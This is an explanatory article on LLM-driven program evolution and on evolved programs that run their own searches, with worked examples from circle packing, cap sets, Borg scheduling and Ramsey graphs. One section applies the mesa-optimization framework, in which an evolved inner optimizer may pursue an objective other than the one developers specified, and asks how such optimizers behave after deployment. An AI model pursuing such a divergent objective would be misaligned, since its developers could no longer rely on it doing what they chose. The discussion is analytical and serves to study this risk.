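# Evolved programs that themselves contain search or optimization procedures

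## Program search and programs that search

In program evolution, a computer generates many versions of a program, runs each one, scores the result, and derives new versions from those that scored well. *EvoAlloc* (Dai, Wang et al., 2026) traces the idea to the genetic programming of the 1980s, which applied variation and selection directly to executable code. In recent systems, a large language model, a neural network that can read and write code, writes the new versions. The best-known of these systems are FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, both from Google DeepMind.

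Some of the programs that survive this process are themselves search procedures. For example, if the task is to fit circles into a square, one surviving program may compute the positions from a formula, while another may try a hundred thousand arrangements each time it runs and return the best. The second program comes from a search over programs, which ends when the developers stop it, and it starts a new search over arrangements with every run.

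### The outer loop

The outer search is the process that generates, scores and selects programs. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) gives the core of this search in six lines of pseudocode, which amount to the following steps.

1. A controller draws a parent program from a database of earlier programs, together with a few others that serve as inspiration.
2. It builds a prompt from these programs and their scores.
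3. The language model answers with an edit: a piece of the existing code and the piece that should replace it.
4. The controller applies the edit, which yields a child program.
5. The evaluator, a fixed piece of code that the user supplies, runs the child and returns one or more scores.
6. The child goes into the database with its scores, and the loop starts again.

Many of the edits can be bad without spoiling the result, because a program that crashes or scores poorly seldom becomes a parent. The user influences the search mostly through the evaluator. Changes that raise the evaluator's score tend to spread, whether or not the user intended them.

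FunSearch gave this loop its first well-known form. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, had the system pick two earlier programs, sort them by score, label them as successive versions of one function, and leave the language model to write the next version. The system discarded any program that overran its time or memory limit or gave an invalid output. To keep the pool varied, it held several separate populations, called islands, and from time to time emptied the worse half of them and restocked each with a copy of a good program from a surviving island. The model wrote only one short function. The human-written code around that function, the skeleton, stayed fixed. After about a million samples FunSearch had, among other results, a program that generates a cap set of 512 vectors in eight dimensions,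 larger than any known before. (A cap set is a collection of points, in a grid with three positions along each axis, of which no three lie on a line.)

FunSearch evolved at most ten or twenty lines of Python, and each evaluation had to finish within twenty minutes on one processor. AlphaEvolve edits whole files of up to several hundred lines, in any programming language, and an evaluation can run for hours on many machines. It also needs thousands of samples, where FunSearch used millions. The longer files and evaluations matter most here because they leave far more room for an evolved program to run its own search.

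Sander (2026), in *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing*, built an outer loop in about 400 lines of Python, ran it overnight on a consumer PC, and paid $27.72 for the language model. The loop keeps a single program rather than a population. At each iteration the model rewrites the whole program, and the new version replaces the old one if its total score is higher. After fifteen iterations, the run had beaten the published records for ten different numbers of circles between 101 and 114, but Sander's log shows that the starting program, already an optimizer, had beaten all ten before the model made its first edit. The edits raised the total score over twelve targets from 59.39 to 59.98, about one percent. The run is therefore good evidence that the outer loop is cheap, but weaker evidence of how much it adds.

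A search over programs examines thousands or even millions of times fewer candidates than a direct search over objects such as packings or graphs, because one call to a language model takes far more compute than one small change to a graph. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, argue that searching over programs can still be worthwhile. Many of the best mathematical objects have short descriptions as code, while the many mediocre ones in which a direct search gets stuck may not. For cases where the best object has no short description either, they used AlphaEvolve to evolve programs that search for the object, a setup they call search mode.

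### The basic search methods

Every search of this sort needs a set of candidates and a number to rank them by. Kirkpatrick, Gelatt and Vecchi (1983), in *Optimization by Simulated Annealing*, call that number the cost function or objective function, a measure of how good a complex system is. A search conventionally minimizes a cost or maximizes a score, using the same methods either way.

Local search starts from any candidate, makes a small change, and keeps the change if the objective improves. Georgiev and colleagues give the example of finding a graph with 50 vertices that has as many edges as possible but no triangles or cycles of length four. The search starts with a random graph, adds or removes an edge, and keeps the new graph if it scores better. When no single change improves the score, the search has reached a local optimum, which may be far worse than the best possible graph.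 Lourenço, Martin and Stützle, in *Iterated Local Search*, describe the space of candidates as divided into basins of attraction, where all starting points in a basin lead to the same local optimum.

Simulated annealing is a local search that sometimes accepts a change for the worse so that it can escape a local optimum. Kirkpatrick and colleagues modelled it on the cooling of solids. The method accepts every improvement, and it accepts a change that worsens the objective by Δ with probability exp(−Δ/T), where the temperature T starts high and falls during the run. Suppose the aim is to maximize the radius of some circles, and a move would reduce it from 0.200 to 0.195, so that Δ = 0.005. At T = 0.01 the probability of accepting the move is exp(−0.5), or about 61 percent. At T = 0.001 it is exp(−5), or about 0.7 percent. The search therefore accepts many worsening moves early in the run and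 few near the end.

A cruder remedy is to repeat the search from different random starting points and keep the best result. This often works well on small problems. Lourenço and colleagues explain that as problems grow, the results of separate local searches cluster more tightly around an average that is a fixed percentage away from the optimum, so another restart rarely finds anything much better. Their alternative is to disturb a good solution, search again from there, and decide whether to keep the result. If the disturbance is too small, the search returns to the solution it started from, and if it is too large, the method becomes equivalent to random restarts. The first edit in Sander's run introduced a method of this kind, called basin hopping.

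Gradient descent applies where the objective f varies smoothly with its variables. The program computes the slope of f at the current point x and takes a step downhill, x ← x − η∇f(x), where η sets the step length. For circles in a square, f might be the total overlap between them, and each step pushes overlapping circles apart. Like plain local search, gradient descent can end in a local optimum.

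All these methods have settings, such as the temperature, the step length or the number of restarts, and a program can adjust them while it runs. A simple adaptive rule lengthens the step when most moves succeed and shortens it when most fail. The code stays the same, but how it searches late in a run depends on what happened earlier.

Evolved programs can combine search methods. In Sander's run, the starting program already used both restarts and a gradient-based optimizer. Later top-scoring programs began from hexagonal lattices of circles and ran several basin-hopping searches in parallel, which occasionally exchanged their best packings.

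### Three programs for one task

A small task shows how differently two programs with the same score can work. The task is to place five equal circles in a unit square, without overlaps, and make them as large as possible. The evaluator takes five centres and returns as the score the largest radius that fits them all. Mathematicians have proved that the best arrangement has four circles in the corners and one in the middle, with a radius of about 0.2071.

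A program can simply print the answer, five pairs of coordinates stored in its code, and score 0.2071. Any search that found those coordinates happened earlier, outside the program.

A program can also follow a rule. For example, it can round the square root of the number of circles, n, up to a whole number k, divide the square into k × k equal cells, and center one circle in each of the first n cells. For five circles, k is 3 and the radius is 1/6, or about 0.1667. A program that builds its answer directly, without comparing candidates, is a constructor.

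Or the program can search:

```
centres = five random points in the square
best = centres
T = 0.01
repeat 100,000 times:
    trial = centres, with one point moved slightly
    change = radius(trial) - radius(centres)
    if change > 0 or random() < exp(change / T):
        centres = trial
    if radius(centres) > radius(best):
        best = centres
    lower T a little
print best
```

`radius` stands for a short function that returns the smaller of two lengths: half the shortest distance between two centres, and the shortest distance from a centre to a side of the square. `random()` returns a number between 0 and 1. With enough moves, and a few restarts when a run does poorly, the loop comes close to 0.2071.

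The loop is an example of runtime search, meaning search or optimization that an evolved program carries out each time it runs. Its inner objective, the quantity it is written to increase, is `radius`. In this program the inner objective equals the evaluator's score, but the two can differ. Another program could fix the radius in advance and minimize the total overlap, and the evaluator would still score it the same way, because it receives only the five final centres.

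If the task changes to six circles, the best radius is about 0.1877. The stored answer is useless because it has only five centres, and the rule gives 0.1667 again. The search program needs only its first line changed to six points, and it then approaches 0.1877. On the original task, however, the stored answer and the search can get practically the same score, so an evaluator that uses only scores cannot distinguish them.

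Real runs show a similar split, and which kind of program wins depends on the task. Xing, He and colleagues (2026), in *Compute Allocation for Self-Evolving LLMs*, examined ten runs in which a small language model evolved programs to place 26 circles of varying size, scored so that 1.0 equals the best published result. Programs that only laid the circles out in rows scored at most about 0.89, while programs that started from the same rows and then called a numerical optimizer reached about 1.0. Optimizers did worse on another task, which was to spread 16 points so that the closest pair is as far apart as possible relative to the farthest pair. Programs that called an optimizer averaged 0.59, against 0.73 for programs that did not. A rule of about fifteen lines, which puts 5 points on an inner ring and 11 on an outer one, scored 0.9603.

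### Being optimized and optimizing

The standard vocabulary for this situation comes from work on neural networks. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls a system an optimizer if it internally searches through a space of possible outputs, plans, policies or similar for those that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". Because the definition requires both the search and the objective to be inside the system, good results alone do not make a system an optimizer.

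Their example is a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle well but runs no algorithm and compares no alternatives. Its designer did the searching, so the cap is optimized but is not an optimizer. The same is true of the stored answer and the grid rule above, no matter how many thousands of candidates the outer search tried before finding them. Only the program with the loop meets the definition. A program that passes its objective to an optimizer from a software library ought to count as well, since the search still happens when the program runs and follows the objective the program supplies.

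Hubinger and colleagues also distinguish the objective that a system uses from its behavioral objective, which is the one an observer would infer from what it does. In a trivial sense, even a bottle cap has the behavioral objective of behaving like a bottle cap. Someone who watched only the output of the stored-answer program might well conclude that it maximizes the radius, although none of its code does so.

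Hubinger and colleagues call an optimizer that searches through algorithms a base optimizer if it finds an algorithm that is itself an optimizer, and they call the algorithm it finds a mesa-optimizer. ("Mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta", below instead of above.) The base optimizer selects by a base objective and the mesa-optimizer by a mesa-objective, but the programmers specify only the base objective. In program evolution, the outer search is the base optimizer, the evaluator's score is the base objective, and the inner objective of an evolved program is the mesa-objective. Hubinger and colleagues offer biological evolution as a loose analogy. Natural selection favors organisms that pass on their genes. Most organisms, such as plants, only carry out habits that selection has tested, but humans make plans, and they plan for things other than spreading their genes.

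"Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019) presents its argument as speculative and focuses on networks trained by gradient descent, where any mesa-objective would be hidden among the numerical weights. Evolved programs are easier to inspect because they search in source code, where a person can often point to the loop and to the line that computes the objective.

Hubinger and colleagues distinguish mesa-optimization from meta-optimization, in which optimizing is itself the assigned task, as when an engineer asks a learning system for a better training algorithm. In mesa-optimization the task is something else, and the optimizer appears because optimizing helps with it. Sander's loop, which started from a solver and searched for better ones, is meta-optimization, as is AlphaEvolve's search mode. The circle-packing runs of Xing and colleagues are closer to mesa-optimization, because their evaluator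 rewarded an arrangement of circles regardless of how the program produced it. In one run, the first call to an optimizer appeared at generation 13, the score jumped from 0.56 to 0.84, and every later champion built on the change.

The boundary between requested and unrequested search is not sharp, because a developer who asks for good packings may half expect an optimizer. Whether a search was requested also does not determine its objective. Even when an engineer requests a search program, the outer loop may be free to rewrite the quantity that the program maximizes.

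Evolved programs therefore raise three questions. The first is whether selection by score tends to produce optimizers, and on what kinds of task. The second is what those optimizers do after deployment, when they may have more time, unfamiliar inputs, or a memory that lasts from one run to the next. The third is whether a developer can find the search inside a program, or forbid it, without losing the performance it brought.

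## Which part of the search is evolved and which part is fixed

The circle-packing program with the loop contained its whole search: the loop itself, the objective and the number of moves. In many systems, people write part of the search and the outer search writes the rest. The outer search may change anything from a single scoring function to the entire search procedure.

### A scoring function inside a greedy loop

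A greedy algorithm builds an answer one piece at a time. It always takes the piece that looks best at that moment, and it never takes a piece back. For the cap set problem, Romera-Paredes and colleagues wrote the greedy algorithm themselves and let FunSearch evolve only the function that decides which piece looks best. Their fixed code amounts to this:

```
for each of the 3^n vectors v:
    priority[v] = evolved_function(v, n)
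capset = empty
while some vector is still allowed:
    v = the allowed vector with the highest priority
    rule out every vector on a line with v and a member of capset
    add v to capset, and rule out choosing it again
return capset
```

Any two vectors c and v lie on a line with exactly one third vector, −c − v (mod 3), so the loop can directly compute which vectors to exclude. The result is always a valid cap set, whatever the priorities are.

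The evolved function receives one vector and the number of dimensions and returns the vector's priority as a number. FunSearch started from a function that returned 0 for every vector. With all priorities tied, the loop takes vectors in dictionary order, and in eight dimensions it ends with the 256 vectors that contain only 0s and 1s. (Any vector containing a 2 is on a line with two earlier vectors, one with 0s in place of its 2s and the other with 1s.) With the best evolved function, the same loop produced 512 vectors, though only four of 140 runs reached that size.

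The loop does very little searching. The priorities never change while it runs, so it could sort the vectors once and go down the list, keeping each one that is still allowed. At each step it picks the allowed vector with the highest priority, and it never compares finished cap sets. Only the evaluator measures the size of the set. Romera-Paredes and colleagues were surprised that this worked so well, because the evolved function has no information about which vectors are already in the set. They also tried programs that used this information in more elaborate ways, but the results were no better.

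In online bin packing, a program must put each item into a bin of fixed capacity before the next one arrives, using as few bins as possible. For every new item, the fixed code in FunSearch's program calls the evolved function to score each bin, then picks the bin with the highest score. FunSearch started from a standard rule called best fit, which chooses the bin that would have the least space left.

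One of the evolved functions depends only on that leftover space. The score is 4 if at most 2 units would remain, falls to 0.9 for 7 to 9 units, and rises again to 0.99 for more than 21. If an item of size 40 arrives and the only two bins with room have 48 and 65 units free, best fit chooses the first and leaves a gap of 8, which later items are unlikely to fill. The evolved function scores the first bin 0.9 and the second 0.99, so the item goes into the second, leaving a more useful gap of 25. The small difference is enough because the loop uses only the order of the scores.

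On a standard set of test problems, best fit used 5.81 percent more bins than a theoretical minimum, and the evolved rule used 5.30 percent more. On the largest problems in the same collection, best fit used 4.94 percent more and the evolved rule 2.47 percent more, although FunSearch had trained only on the smallest problems.

Veličković, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024), in *Amplifying human performance in combinatorial competitive programming*, divided the search the same way for Hash Code, Google's former team programming contest, whose problems are optimization tasks too large to solve exactly, such as scheduling traffic lights for a city. For each of the eight online qualifying rounds from 2015 to 2022, they wrote a greedy algorithm, usually in about 200 lines of Python, and used FunSearch to evolve the scoring function that guides it. The greedy algorithms reached the top one percent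 of teams in all eight rounds with the evolved functions, but in none with the initial ones. In five rounds, the evolved versions beat the winning team. These conditions were favorable because Hash Code teams knew the test inputs in advance and FunSearch could evolve a separate function for each one.

The 2015 problem was to arrange servers in a data center so that the failure of any one row would do the least damage. The greedy algorithm decides which server to place next and which pool to assign it to, so the fixed code passes the evolved function a switch that indicates which decision it is scoring. The initial function earned 348 points. Two hours of evolution raised the score to 405, enough for second place, and a longer run reached 413, enough for first. The final function scores any server that takes up more than 125 slots at −100, which almost bans it, though the greedy loop would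 still choose such a server if no other one fitted.

For the 2018 problem, assigning rides to self-driving cars, Veličković and colleagues divided the search between fixed and evolved code differently. Their fixed code finds the car that will be free soonest and calls the evolved function, which returns a ride for that car instead of a score. The initial function returned the first feasible ride on the list and earned about 3.5 million points on one test input. After two hours, the evolved function checked all the rides and returned the one with the earliest possible pickup, which earned 11.7 million. A later version scored every feasible ride with a long formula of bonuses and penalties, returned the ride with the highest total, and earned 12.3 million.

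The evolved part of the ride program thus contains a small search, with its own objective, inside a larger greedy algorithm that people wrote. This is possible because the interface requires the evolved function to return a choice, so the function can compare the alternatives itself instead of returning one score and leaving the comparison to its caller.

### A formula inside a larger system

Google's data centers use a scheduler called Borg to assign computing jobs to machines. A machine that runs out of memory can take no more jobs even if half its processors are idle, and the idle processors are then stranded. Novikov and colleagues used an early version of AlphaEvolve to evolve the rule by which Borg ranks machines for a job. Let c be the processor capacity that the job needs divided by the processor capacity free on the machine, and let m be the same ratio for memory. The evolved rule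 is

score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m).

Suppose a job needs 4 processor cores and 16 GB of memory, and two machines have room for it.

| | Free cores | Free memory | c | m | Score | Left over after the job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine A | 8 | 32 GB | 0.5 | 0.5 | −3.00 | 4 cores, 16 GB |
| Machine B | 5 | 64 GB | 0.8 | 0.25 | −4.56 | 1 core, 48 GB |

Machine A has the higher score. Machine B would have been left with 48 GB of memory and a single core, so most of that memory would probably have been stranded. The terms m/c and c/m produce this preference because their sum is smallest, at 2, when the job takes the same share of both resources, and grows as the shares move apart. The terms c and m give a higher score to machines on which the job takes a small share of the free resources.

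Borg finds the available machines that can run the job and, taking some other objectives into account, picks the one with the highest score. The evolved formula only calculates the score, with no loops or comparisons. In effect, AlphaEvolve wrote an objective for a search that Google's engineers had written long before.

Novikov and colleagues call the decisions "correct by construction" because the formula only changes the order of machines that Borg has already approved. Even a bad formula could not send a job to a machine that lacks the memory for it. It could still waste capacity, so the evidence for its efficiency is empirical. AlphaEvolve evolved the formula from the one already in use, and a simulator scored the candidates on past workloads. The winner beat the old formula on recent workloads that were not used in the evolution. After Google deployed it across its fleet, measurements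 showed that it recovered an average of 0.7 percent of the fleet's computing resources.

This works much like FunSearch's bin-packing rule, and Novikov and colleagues treat the problem as bin packing with two resources. In both cases the outer search can rewrite only the scores. FunSearch's greedy loop is a page of code that the researchers wrote for the experiment and kept next to the evolved function, but Borg's loop is part of a large production system, and someone who receives only the formula cannot see it.

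An evolved rule can also replace a search. When a chip multiplies large matrices, the software splits them into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the shape of the matrices. Engineers can find that size by autotuning, which tries different sizes and must start again whenever the shape changes, or they can write a rule that gives the size directly. AlphaEvolve evolved such a rule for one of the programs used to train Google's Gemini models, and the program ran 23 percent faster on average than it had with the experts' rule. The search took place during evolution, so engineers don't have to repeat it for each new shape.

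### Search operators inside a fixed loop

Kravatskiy, Khrulkov and Oseledets (2026), in *ImprovEvolve*, let the outer search write considerably more. They kept a basin-hopping loop fixed and evolved the three operations that the loop calls:

- `generate_config` produces a starting solution.
- `improve` takes a solution and returns a better one, if it can find one.
- `perturb` disturbs a solution at random, by an amount that the loop specifies.

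The fixed loop first generates several starting solutions, improves each, and keeps the best. It then repeatedly perturbs and improves the current solution, accepting a result only if it is at least as good. The perturbations start very large, shrink by a factor of 100,000 over a round, and return to being large at the start of the next.

One of their test problems is to fit eleven hexagons of side 1 into the smallest possible larger hexagon. With the settings for this problem, the loop makes ten starts and then fifteen rounds of eleven disturbances, so evaluating one program can involve 175 calls to `improve`. Each call is an optimization in itself. The evolved `improve` method passes a function to L-BFGS-B, a standard gradient-based optimizer, and asks it to minimize

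L + w₁ × (amount sticking out of the container) + w₂ × (amount of overlap),

where L is the side of the large hexagon. It does this in four stages, and from the first to the last it multiplies both weights by a million. In the early stages hexagons can therefore pass through one another at little cost, while in the last stage almost any overlap is too expensive.

The complete program runs one search inside another. The inner search minimizes the weighted sum that the language model wrote, while the outer search, which people wrote, compares only the side lengths of valid packings.

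The best program reached a side of 3.9245, against 3.9301 for AlphaEvolve and 3.9249 for commercial optimization software. With more computing time, the same program set records for 12, 15 and 16 hexagons, although the outer search had scored it only on 11. The margins over the earlier records are about a hundredth of a percent or less. A human expert then edited the evolved code, mainly by switching to a different optimizer and adjusting its settings. The edited version set further records, including for 17 and 23 hexagons.

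Kravatskiy and colleagues also used the same evolutionary software to evolve whole programs for the eleven-hexagon problem, without the fixed loop. Over three runs of each kind, the average side was 3.9261 with the fixed loop and 3.9309 without it. The best whole program produced overlapping hexagons when they used it to pack more than eleven.

On a second problem, finding a function that maximizes a certain ratio, the fixed loop again did better than whole programs evolved with the same software. Its best score was 0.9512, below the 0.9610 that AlphaEvolve had reached. Kravatskiy and colleagues then ran a human-edited version of their program starting from AlphaEvolve's solution and raised the score to 0.9626. They could do this because `improve` and `perturb` accept any solution.

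A further experiment shows how much the result depends on the fixed code. Kravatskiy and colleagues ran the methods evolved for eleven hexagons with different parts of the loop switched off. The best side length was 3.9282 with a thousand starting solutions and no disturbances, 3.9269 with one starting solution and a hundred rounds of disturbances, and 3.9245 with both stages together.

### A whole file

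In AlphaEvolve, the user places two markers in the code to set what can change. The outer search may rewrite anything between them, while the code outside them, the skeleton, stays fixed. If the markers surround a complete search procedure, the outer search can change its loop, objective and settings, or replace the procedure entirely. The outer search can also introduce a search procedure where the code between the markers was originally a function that returns a constant.

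According to Google Cloud's *Define the search space and decision variables*, a guide for AlphaEvolve users, moving the markers that show which code can evolve can change what the run optimizes. For example, a user who wants to keep a simple linear model can mark only the code that prepares its inputs. A user who is open to any model can mark the entire training routine. The guide also says that AlphaEvolve can switch to another software library if the lines that load libraries are inside the markers.

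Language models that are allowed to change a whole program tend to rewrite most of it. Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *CODEEVOLVE*, built an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve and measured the size of its edits on three problems. Between 86 and 94 percent of the edits replaced at least four fifths of the code that the model was allowed to change. The best programs averaged between 167 and 250 lines, depending on the problem. Assumpção and colleagues add that a large rewrite can leave the underlying method unchanged, so these figures do not show how often a program's search procedure changed.

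Letting evolution change more of the search sometimes gives better programs and sometimes worse ones. Novikov and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to look for faster ways of multiplying matrices, starting from a standard gradient-based search. The results were clearly worse when AlphaEvolve could evolve only the function that the search minimizes than when it could change the whole code file.

Romera-Paredes and colleagues found the opposite for a problem related to cap sets. When FunSearch had to write code that ordered all the vectors, instead of a function that scored one vector at a time, none of the five runs found a complete solution, compared with two of five with the usual skeleton. When they replaced the language model with random changes to the code, the results were much worse but still better than they had expected, which they partly credited to the skeleton.

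FunSearch used a small language model from 2023, which might have needed a fixed skeleton to do well. But Kravatskiy and colleagues used models from the much more capable Gemini 3 family, and evolving code inside a fixed loop still worked better than evolving whole programs. A good skeleton supplies a search method that already works, so the outer search can be limited to the parts that depend on the problem. This restriction is a disadvantage when the method itself needs to change.

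### Reading the evolved part together with the rest

A reader who checks only the evolved code can miss an optimizer. The Borg formula is a few lines of arithmetic, with no loop and no call to an optimizer, but the scheduler uses it to choose among machines throughout Google's fleet. The formula is the objective for the scheduler's search, so only the two together meet Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer, and only in the minimal sense of ranking a list of options and taking the best.

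A reader can also make the opposite mistake of taking a loop in the evolved code for a search. Veličković and colleagues tested their method on a second contest, where the task was to draw a boundary around as many mackerel and as few sardines as possible. The evolved scoring function loops over a block of about 30 by 30 map cells, but only to add up the fish in them, and the fixed code compares cells.

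Comments in the evolved code are also unreliable. In the ride-scheduling program, a comment describes a sort by distance, but the code sorts the rides by their position in the list. In the hexagon program, a comment describes swapping two hexagons as a way to escape local optima. Because the hexagons are identical and the code swaps both their positions and their angles, the swap does not change the packing.

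To find out what an evolved function contributes, a reader therefore has to check how the calling code uses the returned value. If the caller ranks options by that value, the function serves as an objective. The reader also has to check that the fixed code stays fixed while the program runs. In the fishing task, Veličković and colleagues gave the evolved function copies of the map, because a function with access to the original could have altered the data the greedy algorithm was using.

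The table shows who wrote each part of the search in the four arrangements.

| What the outer search may rewrite | Loop | Objective | Stopping rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A scoring function in a greedy skeleton (FunSearch, cap sets) | People | Outer search: the priority of each vector | People: stop when no allowed vector remains |
| A formula in a larger system (AlphaEvolve, Borg) | People | Outer search: the score of each machine, which Borg combines with other objectives | People: one choice for each job |
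| Operators in a fixed loop (ImprovEvolve, hexagons) | People for basin hopping; outer search for the steps inside `improve` | People for comparing packings; outer search for the weighted sum inside `improve` | People for the number of rounds; outer search for the stages inside `improve` |
| A whole file (AlphaEvolve, with a complete search procedure between the markers) | Outer search | Outer search, though people write the evaluator | Outer search, within a time limit that people set |

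## How evolved search procedures work

When the outer search writes a whole search procedure, as in AlphaEvolve's work on matrix multiplication, people still have to decide how long each procedure may run, where it starts and how to score it. Georgiev and colleagues used one such arrangement, search mode, whenever they wanted a good mathematical object and did not need to understand how the program found it.

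### Search mode

Each program in search mode is a search heuristic, a procedure that looks for good objects with no guarantee of finding the best one. It receives the best object that the run has found so far, works on it for a fixed time, and returns the best object it can find. The evaluator scores the program by how much it improved on its starting point. Georgiev and colleagues give 100 seconds as an example of the time limit, and Novikov and colleagues, who described the setup earlier, give 1,000. In outline:

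```
best = some valid object
repeat:
    program = the language model's new version of an earlier program
    result = the best object that program(best) finds in 100 seconds
    score of program = value(result) - value(best)
    if value(result) > value(best):
        best = result
```

The setup gets more candidates from each call to a slow language model. Suppose that one call takes half a minute and that a program needs 20 microseconds to make and test one small change to an object. A call yields one candidate if the model writes a constructor, but five million if it writes a search program that runs for 100 seconds. A thousand such search programs yield five billion candidates and use about 28 hours of processor time. Since every evaluation has the same time limit, processor time grows in proportion to the number of calls.

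Calls to the language model can be cheap. On one test problem, Georgiev and colleagues compared an expensive model with one that cost about 15 times less per input token and 30 times less per output token. The cheaper model needed about twice as many calls, but it beat the published record for a few dollars. On a harder problem, the cheaper model never found the most elaborate constructions.

Georgiev and colleagues also report that asking for a search program gave much better results in their experiments than asking for the object directly. This is a general observation, and they give no figures for it.

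### Chains of improvers

Because every new program starts from the best object found so far, different kinds of program do well at different stages. Early in a run the best object is poor, and a program that tries many very different arrangements can improve it a lot. Later, the same program may search for its full 100 seconds without finding anything better, while one that makes small adjustments suited to the problem still makes progress.

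When packing five equal circles into a square, for example, a program that restarts from random positions might raise the radius from 0.12 to 0.20. A second program might then take small gradient steps and raise it from 0.2000 to 0.2071. If programs are scored by how much they increase the radius, the second scores much lower, even though it completed the optimization. The size of an improvement is therefore a poor guide to a program's quality unless the starting points are similar.

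Several such programs, run in sequence, often produce the final object. Someone who saves only the last program and runs it from a random start may fall far short of the record, because earlier programs made most of the progress. Georgiev and colleagues accept that this makes the search harder to interpret, but point out that the object can still be studied; for example, anyone can check whether circles overlap without knowing which programs placed them.

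When AlphaEvolve runs several threads in parallel, each thread can also build on the best objects found by the others. In tests with two to twenty threads, the runs with twenty beat the published record much sooner but made more language model calls in total.

Two of the results come from problems about points on a grid. The first problem is to place as many points as possible on a 64 by 64 grid so that no three form an isosceles triangle or lie in a line with one exactly halfway between the other two. Earlier researchers had found 28 points on a 16 by 16 grid, 56 on a 32 by 32 grid and 110 on the 64 by 64 grid. Because 56 is twice 28, they guessed that 112 was possible, but they failed to find such a set in many months of trying. AlphaEvolve found one in a few days. It also raised the record on the 100 by 100 grid from 160 to 164, which Georgiev and colleagues think is still not the maximum.

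AlphaEvolve found the 112 points with advice from Georgiev and colleagues, who had studied the earlier sets. They wrote in the prompt that the best sets are probably close to having a four-fold symmetry, that the axes of symmetry may not cross at the center of the grid, and that most of the points probably lie near the grid's edge. They do not report a run without this advice, so how much it contributed is unknown. On another problem, they tried AlphaEvolve with and without a hint, and it reached the best-known size only after they gave it the hint that such a size was possible.

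The second problem asks for as many points as possible in an n by n by n grid such that no five lie on a sphere or a plane. AlphaEvolve improved the record by one point for each n from 7 to 10:

| n | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier record | 20 | 22 | 25 | 27 | – | – |
| AlphaEvolve | 21 | 23 | 26 | 28 | 31 | 33 |

Georgiev and colleagues attribute AlphaEvolve's gain over the earlier records to the variety of its programs, because it tried thousands of unusual local search methods until one happened to suit the problem. Faster hardware cannot explain the gain, since AlphaEvolve's programs ran on ordinary processors, which were much slower for this task than the graphics processors used for the earlier records.

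### Scoring a search for Ramsey graphs

Nagda, Raghavan and Thakurta (2026) used AlphaEvolve to evolve search programs for a famous family of problems, and they describe the programs in unusual detail in *Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures*.

A clique in a graph is a set of vertices in which every pair is joined by an edge, and an independent set is one in which no pair is joined. The Ramsey number R(r, s) is the smallest n for which every graph with n vertices contains a clique of r vertices or an independent set of s vertices. For example, R(3, 3) is 6. Among any six people, there are always three who all know each other or three who are all strangers. Five people are not enough. If they sit at a round table and each person knows only the two neighbors, the graph of who knows whom is a pentagon, which has no clique or independent set of three.

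The Ramsey number R(r, s) is at least n + 1 if some graph with n vertices has no clique of r vertices and no independent set of s vertices. Researchers have found almost all the known lower bounds for small Ramsey numbers by computer, usually with a search program written for a few cases.

Nagda and colleagues started AlphaEvolve from a program that returns an empty graph. Each evolved program returns two graphs. The first must be valid, meaning that it contains neither pattern, or the program scores −1. The second, called the prospect, may contain some violations, each of which is a clique of r vertices or an independent set of s vertices. If the first graph has v₁ vertices, the program scores

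- v₁ if the graph is smaller than the best-known one,
- 2v₁ if it is the same size,
- 4v₁ if it is larger.

A prospect with more vertices than the first graph can add a bonus of

½ × max(0, 1 − violations / expected violations).

The expected number is the average for a random graph with as many vertices as the prospect, in which each pair has an even chance of being joined. A group of r vertices contains r(r − 1)/2 pairs, so the probability that all of them are joined is 1 / 2^(r(r−1)/2). The probability that a group of s vertices has no edges is 1 / 2^(s(s−1)/2). With C(v, r) for the number of ways to choose r vertices out of v, the expected number of violations is

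C(v, r) / 2^(r(r−1)/2) + C(v, s) / 2^(s(s−1)/2).

For R(3, 3), for example, the best-known size is 5, so a program that returns the pentagon scores 2 × 5 = 10. Suppose that its prospect has six vertices in two groups of three, with each vertex joined to every vertex in the other group and to none in its own. This graph has no triangles, but each group is an independent set of three, so it has 2 violations. A random graph with six vertices has C(6, 3) = 20 groups of three, each with a 1/8 chance of being a clique and a 1/8 chance of being independent, so it has 20/8 + 20/8 = 5 violations on average. The bonus is ½ × (1 − 2/5) = 0.3, and the total score is 10.3.

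The bonus is at most one half, so it never outweighs an extra vertex in the valid graph. It breaks ties between programs whose valid graphs have the same size by favoring the one that has come closer to a larger graph.

For larger Ramsey numbers, the bonus barely changes as a prospect gets close to having no violations. For R(3, 13), a random graph with 60 vertices has about 4,278 expected violations, almost all of them triangles. A prospect with 40 violations gets a bonus of 0.495, and one with only 4 gets 0.4995. The multipliers make a much larger difference. When Nagda and colleagues began, the best-known graph for R(3, 13) had 59 vertices. A valid graph with 58 vertices scored 58, one with 59 scored 118, and one with 60 scored 240.

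### The evolved program for R(3, 13)

The program that found the 60-vertex graph first builds a highly symmetric graph and then adds vertices one at a time.

The program begins with a cyclic graph. It numbers the vertices around a circle, chooses a set of distances, and joins two vertices whenever the distance between them is in the set. The pentagon, for example, is a cyclic graph with five vertices in which only vertices at distance 1 are joined. Considering only cyclic graphs makes the search much smaller. A graph with 59 vertices has 1,711 pairs that may or may not be joined, but a cyclic graph of that size has only 29 distances to choose from. The program tries random sets of distances and looks for the largest valid cyclic graph.

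The program then adds a vertex and chooses which existing vertices to join it to. If the graph contains an independent set of 12 vertices, meaning 12 with no edges among them, and the new vertex is joined to none of them, all 13 form an independent set and the graph is no longer valid. The new vertex's neighbors must therefore include at least one member of every independent set of 12, which makes them a hitting set for those sets. No two of the neighbors can be joined to each other, since that would create a triangle.

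These two demands conflict, because more neighbors hit more independent sets but create more triangles. No sixth vertex added to the pentagon can meet both. To avoid a triangle, the new vertex can have at most two neighbors in the pentagon, which leaves at least three vertices it is not joined to. Two of those must not be joined to each other, so they form an independent set of three with the new vertex.

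For the much larger graphs in the R(3, 13) search, no working set of neighbors is known in advance, so the program generates several candidates. Some come from hitting sets, some from a large independent set, and some at random. The program gives each candidate a short run of simulated annealing with fast cooling, then keeps the one with the fewest weighted violations. The full annealing run that follows takes a lot of computation, which would be wasted on a poor starting point.

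The full run changes edges to minimize

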